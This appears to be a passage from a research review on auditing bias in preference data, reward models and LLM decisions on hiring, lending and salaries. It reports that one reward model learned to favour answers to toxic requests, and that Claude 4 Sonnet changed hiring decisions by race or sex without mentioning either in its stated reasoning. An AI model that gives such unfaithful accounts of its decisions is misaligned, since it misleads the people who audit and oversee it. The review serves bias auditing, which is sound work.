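A reward model trained on these pairs could easily learn to penalize responses for discussing sustainability, even when the user asks about it. An auditor who knows about the feature can test for that.

An overall effect can also hide a minority of raters with the opposite preference. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs rather than lists had the largest negative effect of any feature, but when Movva and colleagues estimated a separate coefficient for each rater, they found that 18% preferred paragraphs.

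### Changing the votes

In the LMArena pairs with the highest values for refusal, one answer typically declined a toxic request and the other fulfilled it. Voters almost always chose the one that fulfilled it. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the altered data. They tested the model on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score.

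The reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions, where guessing would score 25%, because it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After 1,000 swaps the score was 46.2%, so the 37% gain the paper reports is in percentage points. Changes in other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, were within the margin of error.

Since nothing else in the data changed, the experiment is good evidence that these votes caused much of the poor safety score, but weaker evidence that the new reward model can recognise danger. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes another search without a hypothesis, reports that apologetic refusals in RewardBench 2's safety section almost always belong to the correct answer. A reward model that had only learned to score apologies highly would therefore improve there too. Testing on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such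 as how to kill a computer process, would help show whether the model had learned more than this.

The same swaps changed the ranking of finished models. LMArena converts votes into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A 112-point lead corresponds to winning about 66% of votes against the lower-rated model, so the treatment of refusals matters a good deal to anyone choosing a model by rank.

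### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call a difference between answers a measurable preference if it occurs in a dataset's pairs, regardless of which answers the raters chose, and an expressed preference if it also predicts those choices. Neither the autoencoder nor the descriptions require the raters' choices, so a developer can list the measurable preferences before paying any raters.

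PRISM and Community Alignment show how much a preference dataset depends on the answers people compare. Both projects asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came independently from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question at all. Community Alignment's answers were deliberately varied and differ more in content, for example in whether they recommend luxury or budget travel.

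If the two answers in a pair never differ on some axis, no analysis of the choices can reveal a skew on it. In the regression, z is then 0 for every pair, so every value of β fits the data equally well. If the answers differ only rarely, the skew can be estimated, but imprecisely. For example, if 100 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 set a religious answer against a secular one, the religious answers' share of wins has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the other 99,900 pairs do not reduce it.

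Zhang and colleagues tested how thoroughly a preference can disappear in this way. They had an LLM judge read PRISM's requests and choose, from every pair of answers, the one closer to a fixed value, such as tradition. The judge applied that value more consistently than any human panel would. They then fine-tuned models on these choices. The fine-tuned models expressed the value more strongly than their starting versions in only about half of the comparisons, which is close to chance. When the researchers replaced PRISM's answers with deliberately varied ones, the figure rose to between 70 and 90%. An auditor who finds no religious lean in the choices may therefore have learned little about the raters. The trained model can still lean heavily, because it keeps whatever lean it started with.

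The same limit applies to good behaviour that models already show. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) found words related to fairness in 0.7% of the reasons that raters gave for choosing between answers in the HelpSteer2 dataset, but in 11.5% of PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave. The comparison is rough because the two groups of people differ, but it fits the idea that raters seldom mention fairness when both answers are fair.

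The published lists of features contain little that helps an audit of demographic or jurisdictional bias. Across all seven datasets, only one feature concerns gender (stories with male protagonists, with an estimated effect of zero), and none concerns which country's law an answer assumes. The answers may seldom differ in these ways, or 32 features may be too few to pick out such differences. An auditor could find out by searching for pairs whose answers apply different countries' laws. If there are hardly any, the auditor needs new answers before asking for more ratings.

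### Datasets as written principles

Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process by searching for a short list of principles, a constitution, that lets a language model reproduce as many of the recorded choices as possible.

Their program prompts a language model with one pair of answers at a time, tells it which answer won, and has it propose principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies every remaining principle to every pair and records which answer the principle favors, or "not relevant" if it doesn't apply. The program discards principles that rarely apply and keeps those that agree best with the raters' choices.

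The language model that derives the principles might write down its own preferences instead of those in the data. To test this, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the choices in AlpacaEval, a dataset of general requests. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices it had not seen when given principles derived from 65 reversed choices, compared with 27% without principles, so the principles did contain information from the data.

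To search for biases, the researchers then generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, selected suspicious ones by hand and tested these on about 13,000 choices. Answers that put neutrality ahead of information won 58% of the relevant comparisons in PRISM but 41% in LMArena. Answers with numbered lists won 72% in PRISM and 62% in LMArena. These raw rates do not control for length. The researchers' own ideas of what a bias looks like still influenced which principles they tested, though at a later stage than in a test of a bias named in advance.

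Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own on five datasets, using the top ten features from each dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles missed the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers and the effect of sustainability. Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method, but the results did not always favour it. When both sets were included in one regression on a dataset of safety judgements, eight principles were significant but only four features were, so using both methods seems sensible.

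Two readers may apply the same constitution differently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM judge with a simple majority vote that uses the same principles and counts each one once. The two agreed on 73% of pairs, where chance agreement would be 50%. Different models applying the same principle agreed about 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, compared with 81% when one model repeated the task. Discarding weak principles early and rewriting ambiguous ones raised agreement between the judge and the majority vote to 78%.

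Even then, the judge reproduced only about 65% of the raters' choices. Some of that agreement probably came from the judge's own preferences, which can decide cases that a vague list of principles leaves open. The majority vote did almost as well with the improved principles, with the advantage that an auditor can trace every verdict to the principles behind it.

Principles can also be used to compare raters. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed list of traits with automatic discovery. It calculates a trait's strength by multiplying its agreement with the raters' choices, corrected for chance, by the share of pairs to which the trait applies. Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo had all judged the same 10,000 pairs, so differences in the answers cannot explain differences between the raters. All three preferred longer answers, with a strength of about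 0.31 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for the model.

### Why raters chose, and whether they were wrong

All these methods find correlations between features and choices, and one choice can fit several reasons. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who wrote, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply briefly asked the user to rephrase this in English. The other was longer, named the two unknown words and asked for more context. A rater preferred the longer reply. A language model guessing why might credit the detail, but the rater wrote that the shorter reply sounded dismissive. Written reasons help, although people don't always know why they chose something.

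Stronger evidence requires an experiment in which new raters see the same answer with and without the feature. Reward models are easier to test, because an auditor can edit answers and rescore them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search for reward-model biases that keeps a candidate explanation only if it passes such a test in both directions. A correlation alone can still cause harm for the developer, because a reward model trained on the choices can learn to penalise sustainability even if sustainability influenced no rater.

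These methods also cannot determine whether a preference is wrong. LMArena's voters were wrong by a safety standard to reward answers to toxic requests, but a refusal often fails to give users what they want, and some of the refusals in that 16% of pairs may have been needless. Movva and colleagues applied a safety standard when they swapped the votes, and they swapped only the pairs with the strongest refusals. Sustainability had a slightly larger effect than refusal, and swapping those votes too would have taught the reward model to favour fashion advice that lectures users about the environment unprompted.

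## Do reward models copy their raters' bias or add their own?

Reward models learn some biases from raters' choices and inherit others from the language models they are built on. An audit of the preference data can find only the first kind, so an auditor also has to examine the reward model itself.

Examining a reward model is easier than examining a chatbot. To learn how a chatbot handles the question about the overhanging tree, an auditor has to collect many answers, because the chatbot may word each one differently, avoid the question or refuse. A reward model scores any text, including answers that no chatbot would write. The auditor can write the friendly answer and the legal one, score each once, and see which scores higher and by how much.

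Reward model training depends only on the gaps between scores for answers to the same request. It does not determine whether answers about trees should score higher overall than answers about tax, so comparing scores across requests may be meaningless.

### Comparing scores with survey answers

Researchers can test whose views a reward model favours by giving it an opinion poll. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak (2023) turned US public opinion surveys into OpinionQA, a test that compares a language model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups on topics from abortion to automation. The models' answers differed from the groups' answers about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The models reflected the opinions of some groups poorly, including people over 65 and widowed people.

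Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, adapted the method to seven open reward models, using 493 of the survey questions. The reward model scores every option as an answer to the question, and a softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of option k = exp(rₖ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The next step is to measure how far these shares are from a group's answers. For options with a natural order, Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and by how many steps, to produce the other. The match is the average of 1 − distance / (N − 1) over all questions, where N is the number of options and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

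One question is how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years, with four options from "definitely" to "definitely not". If a reward model scores these options 2, 1, 0 and 0, their shares are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. If a group's answers split 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%, the distance between the two sets of shares is 0.66 steps, and the match is 1 − 0.66 / 3 = 0.78.

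Elle found that the level of the match depended mainly on the reward model. In a similar test on PRISM, the match with all participants combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The ranking of groups by how well they matched varied less between models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67, and it was higher among income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

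The level of the match is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the scores. In the robot example, halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the match to 0.88. If all four options score the same, the match is 0.90, so a reward model that doesn't distinguish between the options does best. The scale could also affect the order of the groups. People with extreme views may agree with one another more than other people do, and a reward model with nearly flat scores will match any group whose members mostly agree badly, whatever the group's views. An auditor can check for this by running the same test on an even split. The similar orderings are also weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, since three of the reward models came from one project, OpenAssistant.

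Elle then tried to improve the match by adding text that told the reward model which group to represent. The text was a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the trait with the answer filled in. Most models matched the target group better without any of these. The effects were statistically significant but small, between 0.06 and 0.15 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A likely reason is that the same text precedes every option, so it can change their order only if the reward model has learned to connect that text with particular answers. Ordinary preference data probably contain few examples of this.

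Elle's tests for stereotypes gave less consistent results. UltraRM was among the most accurate reward models on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups where the correct answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. But in StereoSet, where the options are a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence, UltraRM scored the stereotype highest more often than the opposite for every type of group. An auditor who had run only BBQ would have missed this. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, so the results describe older reward models.

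### Comparing scores with users' choices

Survey options don't look much like a chatbot's replies. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) instead used the scores that PRISM's participants gave to real replies. For each pair of replies, they checked whether the reward model and the participant ranked the two in the same order. A group's agreement rate is the share of its pairs that were ranked the same way, and the disparity is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates.

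Across nine reward models, the disparity was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion, 3 to 8 for location, 4 to 8 for ethnicity and 1 to 6 for gender. The differences by ethnicity were statistically significant in all nine models, those by religion and location in eight, and those by gender in four.

Part of the contrast between religion and gender comes from the measure. The gap between the highest and lowest group tends to be larger when there are more groups or the groups are small. If the groups did not really differ and each group's rate had a standard error of 2 points, the expected gap would be about 3.4 points among three groups and 6.2 among ten. One reward model's 10.1-point gap for religion was not significant, while another's 5.6-point gap for gender was. The significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because they treat every pair as separate evidence although each participant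 supplied many. People who score inconsistently will also agree less with any reward model, so low agreement does not always mean that a model neglects their values.

To see which views the reward model's scores favour, Li and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o answer controversial questions as members of various groups. Answers written as a non-religious person scored 0.9 higher on average than those written as a Buddhist. If two individual answers differed by that much, the predicted chance that a rater would pick the non-religious one would be 71%. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, though, so the Buddhist ones may have scored lower because it portrayed Buddhists clumsily.

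Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the disparity by retraining two reward models to give answers from different groups equal scores, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The average disparity fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other, but accuracy on the four sections of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell by 3 to 11 points. A lower disparity doesn't always mean a better model, since a model that scored every answer equally would have no disparity but would be useless. It can fall because agreement rises for the groups the model served badly or because agreement falls for the others, and Li and colleagues report some of each.

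Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* that groups differ in what they ask, which a test with identical questions can't capture. They collected 2,000 abstracts in each of eight fields from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and treated each field's researchers as an occupational group. Each prompt asked for an abstract to fit a paper's title, and the response was the paper's real abstract. They assumed that experts in every field write equally well, so a fair reward model should give every field the same average score. None of the eight reward models they tested did, and in each model at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly.

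This is weak evidence of unfairness. A two-line mathematics abstract may suit mathematicians and still contain too little to answer the request well. More importantly, the test compares scores across different requests, so a gap between fields need not affect which of two answers to the same request scores higher, or what a language model learns from those scores. The gap would matter if a developer used one cut-off score to filter answers on all subjects.

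Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models are fairer, because the two that led RewardBench had the smallest gaps between fields relative to their average score. But that measure depends on an arbitrary zero point. If two fields average 1 and 3, the gap is 100% of the mean, but adding 10 to every score reduces it to 17%. Nemotron-4-340B, one of those two models, had the second-smallest gap by this measure. But its differences between fields were the second largest of the eight models when the researchers compared them with the spread within fields.

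### The same answer in two dialects

Auditors can use matched texts to avoid comparing scores across different questions. They change one feature of a text, keep its meaning, and compare the scores. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rejected Dialects* with African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sounds, and what they call White Mainstream English. By their standard, a reward model should recognise the better answer equally well in both.

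Researchers tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, in which each item has a request, a better answer and a worse one. They removed the programming questions, translated the remaining 1,843 items by rule into African American Language, and counted how often each model scored the better answer higher in each version. Accuracy was lower in African American Language for all 17 models, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average, and the drop was significant for 12. For the request "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave out a PIN. When the translation dropped the "is", as the dialect allows, the same model scored the answer with the PIN higher.

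A drop like this could come from translation rules that garble a sentence or change its meaning, rather than from the dialect itself. Mire and colleagues therefore chose rules that earlier researchers had tested with speakers. Three speakers of African American Language had checked the ten grammatical rules on more than 2,500 sentence pairs, and each rule was acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. Linguistics students who speak the dialect had rated the output of the ten sound-based spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the texts probably kept their meaning but often read oddly.

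As a further check, Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets in African American Language with a human translation into White Mainstream English. The pairs had no requests and no better or worse answers, so the researchers could compare the two versions' scores but not test whether accuracy fell. With the rule-based translations, all 17 reward models scored White Mainstream English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. With the human-written pairs, six models scored White Mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference.

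The mixed result weakens the claim that reward models generally score the dialect lower. Some of the large effect in the translated texts may be a penalty for unnatural writing. The human-written pairs are not a clean test either, because they are tweets without a request, unlike the text reward models normally score. Pairs of answers written by speakers of the dialect would be a better test than either.

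Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 reward models scored replies in White Mainstream English higher than replies in African American Language, even when the request was in African American Language. Whether this is a bias depends on the standard used to judge it. This preference pushes a language model to answer some users in a dialect other than their own, but the paper cites a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

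All of this could happen even if no rater disliked the dialect. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets, and they suggest that this scarcity partly explains the lower accuracy.

### Reward models for images

Developers also use reward models to improve image generators. The reward models score how well a picture fits the request and how good it looks, and are often trained on people's choices between pictures. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of optimizing generated pictures for these scores. An image generator starts from random noise, and they adjusted that noise in small steps to raise the finished picture's score.

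The researchers started with pictures of people from a known group, such as an Asian woman working as a doctor, and changed them to raise their reward model scores for a prompt that mentioned only the doctor. With the reward model HPS, 89% of the pictures of non-White people ended up classified as White, and with ImageReward, 76% did. White subjects overwhelmingly stayed White. When the researchers lowered the scores instead, the shift toward White subjects largely disappeared. In a separate test, the reward model PickScore increased the share of images flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects.

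Some of this bias probably came from CLIP, a general model that matches images with captions, which was trained on people's rankings to make HPS. Adjusting pictures to score higher on CLIP alone turned 36% of the non-White pictures White. The rise to 89% with HPS suggests that training on preferences made an existing bias much stronger. The figures are uncertain because the researchers also used CLIP to classify race, and adjusting a picture to raise its score on CLIP or a model built on it could change the classification more than it changes what a person sees.

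Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched pictures that differ mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest, even when the accompanying text was unflattering, such as "dishonest". For occupations, scores tended to be higher for the gender that holds more of those jobs in the United States. The matched pictures sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

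Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, shows how much such details can matter. Xu made six versions of each picture, three with darker skin and three with lighter skin, and changed nothing else. On 54 computer-generated faces, the scorer LAION-Aesthetics clearly rated darker skin higher. On 210 photographs of real people, it rated lighter skin higher, but the difference was less than a sixth as large. Mainly, though, the original photographs scored higher than both the lighter and darker versions. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the score by a similar amount, so the drop was mostly due to the editing itself.

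Xu points out that these results don't overturn the earlier audit, because race involves much more than skin tone and the patterns varied among the four scorers Xu tested. But the control is useful for any paired test. In the dialect study, an auditor could make the same number of odd changes that belong to no dialect and see whether accuracy falls just as far. If it did, the 4-point drop would be weak evidence of a problem specific to African American Language.

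### Separating the raters from the starting model

Testing a finished reward model can reveal a lean but not its origin. One way to find the origin is to test the model before and after it learns from a particular dataset. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did so with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and a small reward model from OpenAssistant. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 features, and the researchers fitted a regression:

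score = αᵢ + Σ βₖxₖ + error

Here xₖ is 1 if the text has feature k and 0 if it doesn't, and βₖ is the number of points the feature adds. The term αᵢ is a separate baseline for each request, so the regression compares only answers to the same request and avoids the weakness in Song and colleagues' test.

Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, with other features held constant. Afterwards, it scored them 2.09 points higher. Its bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. The model had learned from the raters, but it had also kept part of its earlier preference for eloquence.

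After training, the reward model agreed with the raters' choices on 74% of pairs, up from 57%, but it still ranked the rejected answer higher on the other 26%. On 8% of all pairs, it had agreed with the raters before training and disagreed afterwards. The reward model may be right in some of these disagreements. Where it disagreed with the raters both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on only 34% of pairs, compared with 86% where the reward model had agreed both times. Revel and colleagues conclude that many of the disputed pairs are ambiguous or badly labelled. A reward model learns patterns, so it can smooth over random mistakes. The two models could also share a bias that the raters lack, which would produce the same figures.

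Another way is to hold either the starting model or the preference data constant and change the other. Li and colleagues compared two reward models built on Mistral 7B but trained on different preference data. The disparity for religion was 14.9 points in one and 9.9 in the other, and for location it was 8.1 and 5.1. The data therefore seem to matter, although the developers may have trained the two models differently in other ways. There is no reliable evidence so far that raters also pass on opinions unrelated to the answers they compare.

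Christian and colleagues instead varied the starting model. Their "Love" and "Freedom" example, described earlier, comes from a broader comparison of ten existing reward models, some built on Gemma and some on Llama. The models scored single words as answers to 54 questions about the best or worst thing in the world. Psychologists have lists of words for agency, meaning individual goals (such as "success" and "ability"), and for communion, meaning relationships (such as "family" and "friendship"). For questions about the best thing, agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, and it reversed for questions about the worst thing.

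Those ten reward models also differed in their training data, so the comparison could not settle the cause. Christian and colleagues next looked at Gemma and Llama themselves, before any reward training, and found the same split in the probabilities the two assign to words. They expressed the difference as a reward. If training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × score), one can work backwards from the old and new probabilities, p and q, to a score proportional to ln(q / p). Very rare words can have huge ratios, so the researchers weighted each one by its average probability:

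weighted score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

A word whose probability rises from 1% to 20% gets a score of 0.31, while one that rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores almost zero. With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, "Freedom" had the highest score of all words for the greatest thing ever, and "Love" had the lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes.

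Christian and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment, training new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the final gap, and it took about 100,000 to remove most of it. That much data did not remove most of the gap for reward models built on a third family, Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, though their training method deliberately preserves some of the starting model's abilities.

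The experiment covers only one-word answers and one pair of values, agency and communion, neither of which is obviously wrong. But it shows why auditing the raters is not enough. Even if a developer recruited a perfectly representative panel, showed it well-chosen answers and recorded every choice correctly, the reward model would still lean towards one value or the other depending on which language model the developer started from. The risk is probably greatest where comparisons are scarce, as when a hospital can collect only a few thousand judgements from doctors. An auditor there should use those judgements to train reward models from at least two starting models, then have each score the same test answers. If the rankings differ, the doctors' choices cannot fully explain them.

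## How are a model's decisions tested for demographic bias?

Reward models only score answers, but finished models also help decide who gets a job interview or a loan. An auditor can test those decisions for bias without knowing whether it came from the raters, the reward model or the underlying language model.

The standard method is the paired test. The auditor gives the model the same application twice, changing only the applicant's name to suggest a different demographic group, and compares the two decisions. A single pair proves little, so the auditor repeats the comparison with many applications and names. If names have no bearing on qualification, the decisions should not favor either group overall.

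### From help-wanted ads to language models

Economists developed the method to study employers. Real applicants differ in experience and schooling as well as race, so a gap in their success rates may not be due to race. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), avoided this problem by sending fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names to help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the experiment in 2022 with about 83,000 applications to large US companies and found a callback gap of about 2 percentage points.

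An auditor can submit the same résumé to a language model hundreds of times because the model can process each request without any record of the earlier ones, whereas an employer would notice two identical résumés.

Anthropic researchers adapted the idea in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan, grant parole or make a job offer, in which "yes" was always the better outcome for the person concerned. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 questions for Claude 2.0. They recorded the probability p that the model gave to "yes", rather than counting yes answers, and converted it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A group's discrimination score is its average difference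 in log odds from a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

When the questions stated race and gender outright, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white. It was less favourable to people over 60. The race effects were smaller when only a name indicated race. Instructions such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal removed most of the differences. Whether the age effect is a bias depends on the decision. For example, a lender may have a reason to consider age before granting a 90-year-old a thirty-year mortgage, but age is irrelevant to a shop refund.

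### When is a difference large enough to matter?

Employers and regulators often summarise a gap with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that the rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and that the federal employment agency calls it "merely a rule of thumb". In the 2004 experiment, the ratio for African American-sounding names was 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

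The rule doesn't account for the number of cases. Suppose a model shortlists 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men. The ratio is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, which fails, but picking 10 of the 20 applicants at random would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 66% of the time. If the model instead shortlists 45% of 5,000 women and 50% of 5,000 men, the ratio is 0.90, which passes, but the gap is five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

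The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 99% of another has an impact ratio of 0.99, although it rejects the first group twice as often.

To find out how many cases an audit needs, the auditor chooses the smallest gap worth detecting. For two separate groups of equal size, the number in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

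where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates. The constant 7.85 gives 80% power at the 5% significance level. For 45% against 50%, n is 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 cases per group. With 300 per group, an audit would detect this gap less than a quarter of the time. Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases.

Paired tests usually need far fewer. Most of the variation between applicants comes from their qualifications, and this cancels when both versions have the same ones. If q is the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ and d is the gap in selection rates, the number of pairs is roughly

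n = 7.85 × (q − d²) / d²

If the decisions differ in 10% of pairs, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 310 pairs, or 620 requests instead of 3,120. The test needs fewer requests only because the two decisions in a pair usually agree. If they were unrelated, q would be 50% and the formula would again give 1,560 pairs.

Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. An auditor who tests 50 name pairs on one résumé mostly learns how the model treats that résumé, just as 50 ratings from one person are weak evidence about a group of raters. If the model's answers vary from run to run, some pairs will also differ by chance, so the auditor should measure how often two identical requests get different answers.

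### What the 2025 and 2026 tests found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real job postings. The profiles in a pair differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" for only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. It gave both candidates the same answer in the other 22,628 pairs, which therefore don't affect the gap. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. By McNemar's test, a split this uneven would practically never occur if each of the 1,396 pairs with differing answers were equally likely to favour either candidate.

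None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and these differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. This is possible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine the models' training.

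A second large test found almost no difference between racial groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, ranked, and accepted or rejected job applicants, credit applicants and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. Black-associated names scored about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as the largest demographic effect.

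A null result like this might only mean the test is too weak. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial disparities in some rankings to see whether their analysis would detect them. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. The study also had only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision.

One of their side tests shows how easily an auditor can lose the benefit of pairing. When they reworded the instructions for part of the hiring data, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but in that subset those names happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

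Both studies used short, plain prompts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added the kind of text an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt also warned against bias. The gaps in interview rates were close to zero with plain prompts but reached 12 percentage points with the added details, always in favour of Black or female candidates. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Removing the company text's praise of diversity made little difference.

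An auditor would not have found the bias by reading the models' stated reasons. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning.

Bias also depends on the kind of decision. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions for two genders and six ethnic groups. Every model's estimates were higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8% on average. A model could therefore invite women to interview slightly more often and still suggest paying them less.

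The largest gaps in these studies come from lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each application, replacing the neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents but not the applicant's race. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rejected 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York State and 34.0% of the matched versions. The approval rates were therefore 45.3% and 66.0%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.69.

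Mistral 7B rejected the two versions almost equally often, but when it rejected both, it usually listed more reasons for the minority neighbourhood, which gives the applicant more to fix before reapplying. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably help, and some widened the gap. All four models in the study were small, and real lenders had rejected all the applications, so the results cannot be used to estimate what happens to borrowers in general. They do show that an audit that varies only names can miss bias triggered by an address.

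### What else does a name signal?

Keita and colleagues cite evidence that people infer education, income and citizenship from names, as well as race and sex. Names also go in and out of fashion, so Dorothy suggests an older applicant than Madison does. A model that favors Emily over Lakisha may be responding to race, assumed social class, or both. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class, but that result may not apply to language models.

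A lower rate for an applicant called Lakisha is unfair whether the model is responding to the race or the class her name suggests. The cause matters to a developer who wants to fix the model, and to an auditor who wants to generalise from the names tested to everyone in the group. Using many names per group reduces the influence of any one name, but it does not help if most names on one list suggest a lower income than those on the other. To separate race from class, the auditor has to choose names that people rate as similar in class and age, or vary class within each racial group.

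Other cues raise the same problem. In the salary study, the male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. For example, the women were "empathetic" people managers and the men "decisive" technical leads. Keita and colleagues used 300 résumés to separate the two influences, also giving men the female wording and women the male wording. The male wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and assigned recruiter role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Some of the wording effect may not be bias, since technical leads and people managers can earn different salaries.

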